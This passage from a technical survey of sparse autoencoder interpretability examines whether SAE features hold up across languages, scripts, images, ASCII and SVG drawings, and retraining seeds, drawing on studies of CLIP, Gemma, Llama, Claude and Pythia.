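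To see whether the probes depended on these features, they ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the quarter of those features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. These results may apply only to the probes, because a probe can use information that the model itself ignores.

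They therefore also steered the model while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept they picked one feature by hand and held it at a multiple of its highest normal activation. This often changed the intended concept, for example turning a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and rarely changed the other grammatical concepts. For some concepts a single feature wasn't enough. On more natural sentences, they had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some outputs were nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

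Another concern is that the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Such an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature that only matters for Turkish plurals, so its dictionary may make the languages look more alike than they are in the model. The SAEs do reconstruct activations for other languages well, which reduces the concern but doesn't eliminate it.

### Features tied to one language or script

Other researchers have found features that respond mainly to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran models on translations of the same sentences and scored each feature by its mean activation on one language minus its mean activation on nine others. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the top feature for most languages scored far above the rest. Ablating the top two features for a language made the model much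 worse at predicting text in that language but affected its predictions in other languages much less.

Features associated with a particular language respond to the surrounding language as well as to the words themselves. When Deng and colleagues put the opening of a Spanish sentence before a French noun, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the French feature became less active. A feature labeled with one language can also respond to another. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

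The number of language-specific features depends on the definition. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) required a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens in one language and less than half as often in each of 14 others. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This is consistent with the model converting text into partly language-independent concepts and later turning them back into a particular language. It may also partly explain why Karne's features did worse on Serbian in deeper layers.

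Andrylie and colleagues also show that a feature's automatic label can leave out the language. Two of their features fire mainly on English, but neither label mentions English. One label describes conversational fragments, and the other describes numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing.

The results that seem to conflict most with Karne's come from Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They took languages such as Hindi and Chinese, converted the text into Latin letters, and compared the language-specific units before and after. (Units here are neurons or SAE features.) To find these units they used the entropy of a unit's activity across languages:

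H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the rate at which the unit fires in language k, divided by the sum of its rates in all languages. A unit that fires on 30% of Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of two other languages has an entropy of 0.28. One that fires equally often in all three has the maximum entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10. Verma and colleagues kept units with low entropy.

The overlap between the units for the original script and the Latin version was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of a sentence reduced the overlap much less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, it often stayed above 0.7 after shuffling. This suggests that the units respond more to characters and words than to grammar.

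I think both sets of results can be right, because they cover different features. Karne counted every feature that was active on a sentence, including those for its subject matter. Verma and colleagues kept only units that fire mainly in one language, which excludes most features that respond to meaning in any language, so it isn't surprising that the remaining units depend on the script. As Karne points out, Latin-script Hindi produced by a conversion program is also rarer in ordinary text than either Serbian script, so Verma and colleagues' test changes how familiar the text is as well as its alphabet. Their result suggests that "Devanagari script" may be a better label for a feature labelled "Hindi", but it is much weaker evidence about a feature labelled "disease".

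A feature can also track the language without controlling it. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that SAE features in the later layers of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model clearly separate closely related target languages, but changing the activations at the last token of the prompt did not change the language of the output. In the middle layers, they found a single direction that could switch the output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect.

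### When a more specific feature takes over

Absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" fires and the general "maths" feature stays at zero, can cause misses even in English.

Suppose a layer represents maths as the direction (1, 0), and algebra adds (0, 1) to it. A text about geometry gives (1, 0), and a text about algebra gives (1, 1). An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both would fire at strength 1 on the algebra text, so their activations would sum to 2. But the SAE could also give its algebra feature the direction (0.71, 0.71), which already includes maths. This feature alone reconstructs the algebra text at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty on this sum is lower, so training favours this solution.

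The encoder can easily produce it. If the maths feature's row in the encoder is (1, −1), its score is 1 on geometry and 0 on algebra. Training similarly favours it in an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations, because the algebra text then uses one of the k places instead of two.

The maths feature's top examples are all about maths, so its label won't show that the feature is inactive on algebra. Ablation can also mislead, because removing the maths feature changes nothing on an algebra text, even though the algebra feature's direction still contains the maths concept.

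Absorption could account for some of the Serbian misses. If the dictionary had a feature for sport in Serbian Cyrillic, that feature could replace "Olympic athletes" on the sentence about the skier. But a dictionary with only 16,384 features seems unlikely to have one that specific. Karne raises the opposite possibility, that a more general feature fires instead because the model represents rare kinds of text less precisely. Karne did not examine which features fire in place of the missing ones.

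Some evidence suggests that misses become more common as dictionaries grow. Tian and colleagues tested whether features fire on new texts that resemble their known examples. The average success rate fell as the SAE got wider, in all seven types of SAE they compared. Absorption could explain this, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific features. The features could also be narrower than their examples suggest. A researcher can distinguish these explanations for a given feature by checking the texts it misses. If absorption is the cause, a more specific feature should be active on those texts, and its direction should partly overlap with the silent feature's. In the maths example, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71.

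## Does the same feature respond to the concept in pictures and in words?

Paraphrases and translations are all text, so a feature that responds to all of them can still be tracking some property of text that they share. A photograph of a bridge has no spelling, punctuation or sentence length, so a feature that responds to both the photograph and a written description of the bridge is probably not tracking a property of writing. Neuroscientists found human brain cells that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words about fifteen years before anyone found similar neurons in CLIP, the best-known artificial example.

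### From concept cells to the Spider-Man neuron

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues, who had recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, reported that some neurons respond to one particular person. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells. The most famous one, as OpenAI recounts, responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. The lack of response to other names works as a discriminant test, because it shows that the neuron doesn't respond to names in general.

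Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI model made up of an image network and a text network trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. One neuron in the image network responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in the older InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

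The image network receives the word "spider" as pixels, so this test compares two kinds of picture. Goh and colleagues also considered agreement between the image and text networks, but found it less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce that agreement.

They labelled most neurons informally, by looking at images and written words that strongly activated them and at synthetic images optimised to do the same. Of 50 sampled neurons, they judged 76% interpretable, found that another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and couldn't interpret the remaining 6%.

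They examined three neurons more carefully, but not the Spider-Man neuron. For each, they divided the range from the most negative to the most positive activation into equal steps and collected the same number of images from each step. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. For the neuron they had labelled "Donald Trump", the person sorted about 650 images. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

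This procedure shows what the neuron fires on, but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of Trump, and the neuron stays near zero on 500 of them and on 900,000 other pictures. A sample of 50 of these near-zero pictures would contain, on average, 50 × 500 / 900,500, or about 0.03, of the missed ones, so the person sorting them would almost certainly see none.

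Goh and colleagues therefore also started from the concept. They searched the web for various people "giving a speech at a microphone" and compared the neuron's activations. The scene stays roughly constant while the person changes, so this is also a discriminant test. The neuron responded strongly to Trump, more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and negatively to Martin Luther King Jr. "Trump and things associated with him" seems a better label than "Trump".

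The best label can also depend on how strongly the neuron fires, so looking only at the images that activate it most can miss part of what it responds to. A neuron labelled "East Africa" fired most strongly for flags and country names, but at medium strengths, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity.

A neuron can connect words and pictures through spelling. Goh and colleagues mention an "angel" neuron that responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. If a researcher had labelled it "California" and tested it only on those two inputs, the label would have seemed correct for both words and pictures. Testing the neuron on a painting of an angel would have exposed the mistake.

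### Written words that override the picture

If a neuron fires for both an object and the object's name, writing the name on a picture should activate the neuron. Goh and colleagues tested how this affects classification by pasting a short text at eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs. They counted how often a classifier built on CLIP chose the target class. The text changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels.

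| Text on the photograph | Class they aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers had picked these texts by looking for neurons sensitive to writing and searching for class names that worked, so random words would do worse. Handwritten labels on real objects also often changed the classification.

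Whether the neuron's response is an error in these cases depends on the neuron's label. OpenAI calls the neuron behind the piggy-bank error a finance neuron, and dollar signs on a photograph of a dog are related to finance. The label "piggy bank" would be wrong, since the photograph doesn't contain one. A neuron that responds to both a thing and its name tracks whether the thing is shown or mentioned. To find out whether a feature follows the object or the writing, a researcher needs pictures in which the two disagree, such as a dog with "shark" written across it. Photographs of sharks and pictures of the word "shark" can't separate the two.

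In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded to "thank you" in several European languages, but no case in which the image network connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. The network did recognise many of these scripts, and an Arabic word would activate a neuron for the corresponding region.

### A feature found in text that fires on photographs

CLIP is trained to connect pictures with words. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a similar connection in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that accepts both text and images. They trained SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, using only text inputs. One of the 34 million features in their largest SAE fires on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. Because the SAE was trained without images, the connection must already exist in the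 model's activations.

To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well it fit roughly 1,000 text activations of the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean description of the activating words). Strong activations scored very well. Weaker activations also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

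*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that weak activations are far more common than strong ones. At the median activation, the label counts as irrelevant on Anthropic's own scale. One commenter argues in reply that researchers should weight activations by their strength. Templeton and colleagues also expect the strongest activations to affect the model's behaviour most.

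A feature can fire mostly on unrelated text even though most of its total activation comes from the bridge. In a made-up example, a feature fires 900 times at strength 0.1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 5 on the bridge. The bridge accounts for only 10% of the firings but about 85% of the total activation (500 of 590). A report that a feature "fires on images" should therefore include how strongly it fires on them, compared with its activations on text and on unrelated images.

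Templeton and colleagues used images only as examples and rated only text, so the evidence for the label is weaker in pictures than in words. A comparable test with pictures could include other red suspension bridges and views of San Francisco without the bridge. The researchers ran a good test with similar near misses in text for another feature, which they labelled "code error". It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in the programming languages Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no typo.

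Misses were harder to measure, partly because it's difficult to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every text.

None of this shows that the model uses the feature when it processes pictures. Holding the feature at ten times its maximum activation made the model begin to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but that experiment involved only text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons that respond to image content in a network pretrained only on text, and reports that changing their activity can remove concepts from the resulting image captions.

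### Eyes made of characters and code

Text can also contain pictures. ASCII art draws with keyboard characters, and SVG code describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) used both to test features in language models, and reported the results in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The model receives text rather than pixels in these tests, but the text can depict an eye without using the word "eye".

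They had Claude draw smiley faces in both formats, then removed every comment and description from the code. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a feature that fires on prose about eyes in several languages also fired on the eyes of both faces. They then varied the drawings to see what the feature depended on.

| Input | Does the "eye" feature fire on the eyes? | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete faces without comments | Yes | It responds only to words for eyes |
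| An @ without the lines that begin a face | No | It responds to the character @ |
| Small circles without a larger circle before them | No | It responds to small circles |
| Eyes placed above an otherwise complete yellow face | No | It responds to eyes anywhere in the drawing |

The failure in the last row doesn't count against the label, because a language model's activations at any point depend only on the text so far. A small circle at the top of an SVG file could turn out to be an eye, a wheel or the sun. Once the ASCII drawing had the top of a head, or the SVG drawing had a circle for the face, the model had enough context and the feature fired.

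The activation still depended somewhat on surface details: the number of characters in each line of ASCII art, the colours of the SVG circles and the dimensions of the drawing. Tarng and colleagues nevertheless describe the features as fairly resilient to changes in colour and radius. Perhaps these details affect how much the drawing resembles a face, and the feature stays active despite moderate changes once the resemblance is clear.

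The results were less clear for an SVG drawing of a dog. Using a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Tarng and colleagues again found features for eyes, mouth and nose that fired on both the drawing and an ASCII face. Each feature fired most strongly on the matching part, but the eye feature also fired on the dog's ears and nose, which doesn't fit the label "eye". "A shape that could be an eye" would fit better, and so might "a small part of a face". Comparing the feature's activations on prose about eyes, ears and noses could help decide between these labels.

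In the original file, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the curve of the dog's left jowl, which forms part of the mouth. It also fired slightly at the start of the code for the tail, but stopped as soon as the coordinates began. When Tarng and colleagues moved the code for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature instead fired most strongly on the dog's red collar, and continued to fire on the bell.

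This rules out a feature that only follows the mouth's coordinates, since the picture was almost the same. The feature could still be responding to the collar's color and shape, since a rounded red rectangle could easily be a mouth in another drawing, or to its closeness to the eyes, both in the picture and in the code. Tarng and colleagues leave the question open. One way to separate the two explanations would be to make the collar blue and jagged without moving it, then restore its color and shape and move it further down the file.

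When a mouth feature fires on a collar, the usual definition counts it as an error. The feature might instead track shapes the model treats as mouths, but that description could explain away any error unless there is separate evidence of how the model treats the shape. For example, a researcher could have the model write a comment after each shape and check whether it writes "mouth" after the collar when the feature fires there.

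Claude had drawn this dog, so the features might depend on habits in Claude's drawings. Tarng and colleagues then tried a dog drawn by a person and found similar features for eyes, mouth, legs and head. The nose came before the eyes in this file, and no nose feature fired until they moved the nose below the eyes. One more drawing is little evidence of how often the features would work on human art.

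### Turning a smile into a frown

The experiments on the drawings show what makes a feature fire. Tarng and colleagues also tested whether features can change what the model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, the model copied the face with the smile slightly lower. When they steered negatively on a "smile" feature, it drew a frown, and at about half that strength it drew a straight mouth.

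In the original code, the mouth is the curve `M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60`, which starts at (30, 60), ends at (70, 60) and bends towards (50, 80). Vertical positions in SVG increase downwards, so the middle of the mouth is 10 units below its corners, forming a smile. Changing the 80 to 60 would make the mouth straight, and changing it to 40 would produce a frown. The model can therefore reverse the expression without writing any word about emotion.

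They had found the feature by looking for activations on ordinary sentences about smiles, so its effect on a drawing is good evidence that its role extends beyond the word "smile". Steering on it also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Steering positively on a "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and steering on a "wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. These results make it less likely that strong steering on any feature would produce a frown, although steering negatively on unrelated features would be a fairer control.

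The steering results don't confirm the labels "eye" and "mouth", because they involved different features. The evidence for those two labels is only what makes the features fire. Tarng and colleagues call the smile feature a motor feature, meaning that it mainly makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, here "smile". The features that responded to parts of the drawings were less effective for steering. Both steering and activation support the label "smile", since that feature also fires on the ASCII face just before the smile.

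Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They examined a few chosen drawings and features. The results show that one feature can respond to a concept in prose, ASCII art and code, but they can't show how common such features are.

### Most image-text features serve one medium

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked at whole dictionaries instead of chosen examples. They studied four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Such models turn each image or caption into a single vector, called an embedding, and place both kinds in the same space. They trained SAEs on embeddings of both kinds and gave every feature a modality score:

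modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A feature whose activation averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.9. One that fires only on captions scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar measure for CLIP, the Modality Dominance Score.

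In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average activation, almost all of the weight was on features that responded mainly to one medium. They also varied the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. This changed how many features of each kind the SAE learned, but the most active ones stayed largely the same.

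The score compares only the amount of activation. A feature could fire on dogs in pictures and on questions in captions and still score 0.5. So even features in the middle of the range need a separate test with matching pictures and captions.

At the other extreme, a score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean the feature's direction is related to images. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction to predict whether an embedding came from an image or from text. Many of the most active features predicted this very well. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though most features fired on only one medium.

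They attribute this to how an SAE selects features. As an invented example, suppose an SAE keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A photograph of a dog scores 5.0 for "outdoor photo", 3.0 for "dog" and 2.5 for "grass", so the dog feature stays active. The caption scores 4.0 for "short description", 3.5 for "present tense" and 2.9 for "dog", so the dog feature is set to zero even though its raw score hardly changed. A researcher can detect this by checking the raw scores before the selection step.

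Image features can still be matched with text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues do this with a "bridge score", which multiplies how strongly an image feature and a text feature fire together on matching inputs by the cosine between their directions. The score links an image feature for surfboards, for example, with a group of related text features. If a text feature for surfboards doesn't fire on photographs of them, its label may still be correct for text, and a different feature may respond to the photographs.

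### Why one concept can get two features

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give another explanation for this modality split in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They argue that a concept often has different directions in images and in text, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then ran both on matching pictures and captions. To find features for the same concept, they correlated each image feature's activations with each text feature's across the pairs. They also measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions (1 minus their cosine similarity), which is 0 when the directions are identical.

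One pair that responds to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which is a cosine similarity of 0.58 or an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair that responds to policemen had a distance of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. In all four models tested, pairs with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 usually had clearly different directions.

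Some of this distance could come from the analysis. Two SAEs can learn somewhat different directions even from the same embeddings, so the distance between two separately trained text SAEs would be a useful baseline. Two features can also be correlated without representing the same concept. For example, a picture feature for baseball bats and a text feature for baseball games would often fire together, but we would expect their directions to differ because they represent different concepts.

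Lee and colleagues also prove that if pictures and their captions don't have identical embeddings, at least one concept must have two directions. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. But a photograph of a baseball game might show clouds and advertising that the caption leaves out, so their embeddings would differ even if every concept had a single direction. The measured angles are therefore better evidence than the proof.

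If the directions do differ, it's easy to see why an SAE would learn two features. Take one concept with direction φ in images and ψ in text, both of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine between them. An SAE with a feature for each direction can reconstruct both without error. If it has only one feature, the best compromise is the direction halfway between them. The squared error for an input of strength z is then:

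error = z² × (1 − ρ) / 2

For the baseball pair, ρ is 0.58, so a shared feature would leave an error of 0.21z², or 21% of each vector's squared length. The reconstruction loss doesn't reward the SAE for using the same feature in both media, so the SAE does better with two features.

This argument assumes that the SAE has enough features for every direction. When it doesn't, some directions must share a feature, and those at small angles to each other are more likely to do so. They might be the image and text versions of one concept, or two different concepts. In experiments on synthetic data, Lee and colleagues found that a shared SAE merged directions that were close but not identical. So finding one feature for both images and text doesn't prove that the model has one direction for them.

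The Golden Gate Bridge feature is compatible with all of this. Suppose text about the bridge lies along one direction and photographs of it lie about 55 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.58. A photograph with strength 10 would still score 10 × 0.58 = 5.8 on the text direction, which could easily make the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE only on text, so nothing in its training pushed it to learn a separate feature for photographs. An SAE trained on both might have split the concept in two.

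The models also differ. Lee and colleagues studied models like CLIP, which produce one embedding for a whole picture or caption, and left language models that accept images for future work. Claude's middle layer has activations for every token, and Claude was trained on a different objective, so the amount of splitting in CLIP is not a good estimate of how much to expect in Claude.

### When training rewards the agreement

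Researchers who want one feature per concept can change the loss. One method, the group-sparse autoencoder of Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), adds a penalty that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same feature. As Lee and colleagues describe it, if feature j has activation aⱼ on the picture and bⱼ on the caption, the penalty is:

λ × Σⱼ √(aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

Suppose baseball has strength 1 in both media. With separate features, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and reconstruction is perfect. With one shared feature, both activations are 0.89, so the sum falls to √(0.89² + 0.89²) = 1.26, but the combined reconstruction error is 0.42. Sharing gives a lower total loss than separate features when λ is above 0.42 / (2 − 1.26), or about 0.57. When λ is above about 1.26, leaving the concept out of the SAE gives the lowest loss.

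Lee and colleagues compared this method with their own, which trains separate SAEs and then pairs their features to maximize total correlation. They used CLIP embeddings and gave each method the same number of parameters. The retrieval column shows how often a correct caption ranked first for a picture. The last column shows how often the features identified the right class for a photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

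| Method | Reconstruction error | Caption retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both media | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs without pairing | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs with pairing | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The penalty improved both measures of agreement but made reconstruction about 17% worse. Pairing did much better than the penalty on retrieval and avoided the loss in reconstruction, but the penalty did slightly better on ImageNet. These numbers come from the group that developed the pairing method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Separate SAEs without pairing are a good control because their features are in arbitrary order, so they score almost zero.

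If a feature fires on both baseball pictures and baseball captions after training with such a penalty, that is weak evidence for the label "baseball". The loss favors any feature that fires on both a picture and its caption, whatever the two have in common. A feature for outdoor team sports would also fire on both, so the agreement doesn't show which label is correct. The same problem arises when researchers train one dictionary for several models.

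Pairing features after training only partly avoids this problem. The procedure searches thousands of candidates for high correlations, so the correlations of the chosen pairs partly reflect the search itself. Repeating the search with shuffled captions would show how high the correlations get by chance. Shuffling the captions during training would provide a similar control for the group-sparse penalty.

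Tests on new material are more informative. Lee and colleagues trained their SAEs on one collection of pictures and captions and measured retrieval on another, so the SAEs hadn't just memorised the pairs. But baseball and outdoor team sports appear together in both collections. To tell whether a feature tracks baseball or outdoor team sports in general, one would need pictures and captions of other sports, such as cricket. A baseball feature should stay inactive on both the pictures and the captions.

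Steering can also test whether a feature's label carries over from text to pictures. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues used captions to choose the text feature most associated with the object. They then took its partner in the image SAE and added that direction to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object. If the label carries over, the other pictures nearest to the changed embeddings should contain the object. Pairing did better on this test than the training penalties. How much the test shows depends on the object. Most photographs of baseball bats show baseball games, so a direction for the game would also retrieve many pictures with bats.

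## Does the feature come back when the dictionary is trained again?

An SAE trained with a different random seed might not find the same features. If a feature labelled "baseball" appears only with one seed, it is a poor guide to what the model represents, even if it does well on new wordings and pictures. Researchers therefore also retrain the SAE with a new seed and look for the feature again.

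### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

An SAE's features come in arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no special connection to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore compute the decoder cosine between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other, which takes about 268 million cosines for two dictionaries of 16,384 features each. They then use these cosines to match features in one of two ways.

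Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each old feature with the new feature that has the highest cosine with it. Hungarian matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one-to-one so that the total cosine is as high as possible. The two methods can produce different pairs, as in this made-up example with two features in each dictionary.

| | New feature P | New feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
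| Old feature B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with P. If a match needs a cosine of at least 0.7, both count as found, although the new dictionary has only one feature for the two of them. Hungarian matching can use P only once and maximises the total cosine, so it pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.4, rather than A with P and B with Q, for 1.2. A then counts as missing, even though its cosine with P is the highest in the table. Such cases seem to be rare in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

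The usual cutoff of 0.7 is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activation vectors, is typically within about 1/√768, or 0.036, of zero. The best of many random cosines is higher. Among N random directions in d dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

For N = 16,384 and d = 768, this is about 0.16, and the formula slightly overestimates.

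The directions in a real dictionary aren't random, though, because SAEs learn directions that help to reconstruct activations, and activations vary much more along some directions than others. The features of two dictionaries could therefore point towards the same region of the space without any feature appearing in both. SAEs trained on an untrained network give a more realistic baseline, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features reappear in that case.

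A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and two directions at that angle share only about half of their squared length, so matched features might still differ in meaning. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model label each feature in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the cutoff seems reasonable.

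### How many features come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They ran Hungarian matching on the decoder directions and again on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

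Features without a match can still have good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Features that reappeared in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but a high label score doesn't show that a feature would reappear after retraining.

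Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other dictionary, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The actual share was about 35%. Some features must therefore be very likely to reappear while others have almost no chance, a difference that an average over the whole dictionary hides.

### The reappearance probability of a single feature

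Gerasimov and colleagues measured this chance for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, with k set to 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its features i as:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

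Two features match here if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The mean probability that a feature had a match in another run was about 0.75, but few features were near the mean. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Depending on the experiment, 45 to 52% of the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable.

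The mean of 0.75 isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a test that ignored the encoder. The share of unstable features also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 it fell from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10, and in Gemma 2 2B it ranged from 4.2% down to 0.5%.

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a feature reappears. A feature with a 0.75 chance of reappearing in any new run would reappear in all of five new runs about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so five matches in a row don't show that it is stable. With 95 new runs, the standard error for this feature's estimated probability is about 0.04.

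The two groups differ in how often they fire and in what kind of label they get.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Example of a label | the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions | the substring "Tor" at the start of words |

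The word counts cover only labels with detection scores above 0.7, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the difference. After seeing 50 examples from each group, GPT-5 could use the labels alone to tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

Reconstruction also depends mostly on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues set a random selection of stable features to zero and compared the effect with removing four times as many unstable ones. Four average unstable features have a combined firing rate of 0.72%, against 0.44% for one stable feature, so the larger number more than makes up for their lower individual rates. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations. These results don't show whether two matched features have the same effect on a model.

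A feature that fires on one token in a million can hardly change the average loss, but it might be the one a researcher wants to monitor. Rare features are also the least likely to reappear when the dictionary is retrained. In SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common features.

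Song and colleagues explain this using synthetic data whose true features they knew. When the SAE had too few features to represent all the true ones, common groups of true features received more than their share. The number of SAE features for a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. A rare group gets too few SAE features to cover all its true features, and different runs can cover the group in different ways.

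### Different axes in the same subspace

When a feature doesn't reappear, the new dictionary may not cover that part of the activation space, or it may cover it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for much of the instability.

Suppose one SAE has learned the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has learned (1, 1, 1)/√3. The second SAE's direction lies in the subspace spanned by the first SAE's directions, so the first SAE can reproduce it by activating its three features equally. But its cosine with each of them is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Since this is below 0.7, the feature counts as unmatched.

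Every feature in a subspace can go unmatched in this way. The directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are at right angles to each other and span the same three-dimensional space as the old directions, but none has a cosine above 0.667 with any of them. The problem can get worse with more dimensions, since an equal mixture of ten axes has a cosine of only 0.32 with each.

Sparsity often determines which directions the SAE learns. If a text usually contains only one of three concepts, a dictionary with one direction per concept needs one active feature, whereas a rotated dictionary needs two or three. Every run should then learn the first dictionary. The choice becomes ambiguous when many features share a few dimensions, because many equally sparse combinations of features can produce the same vector.

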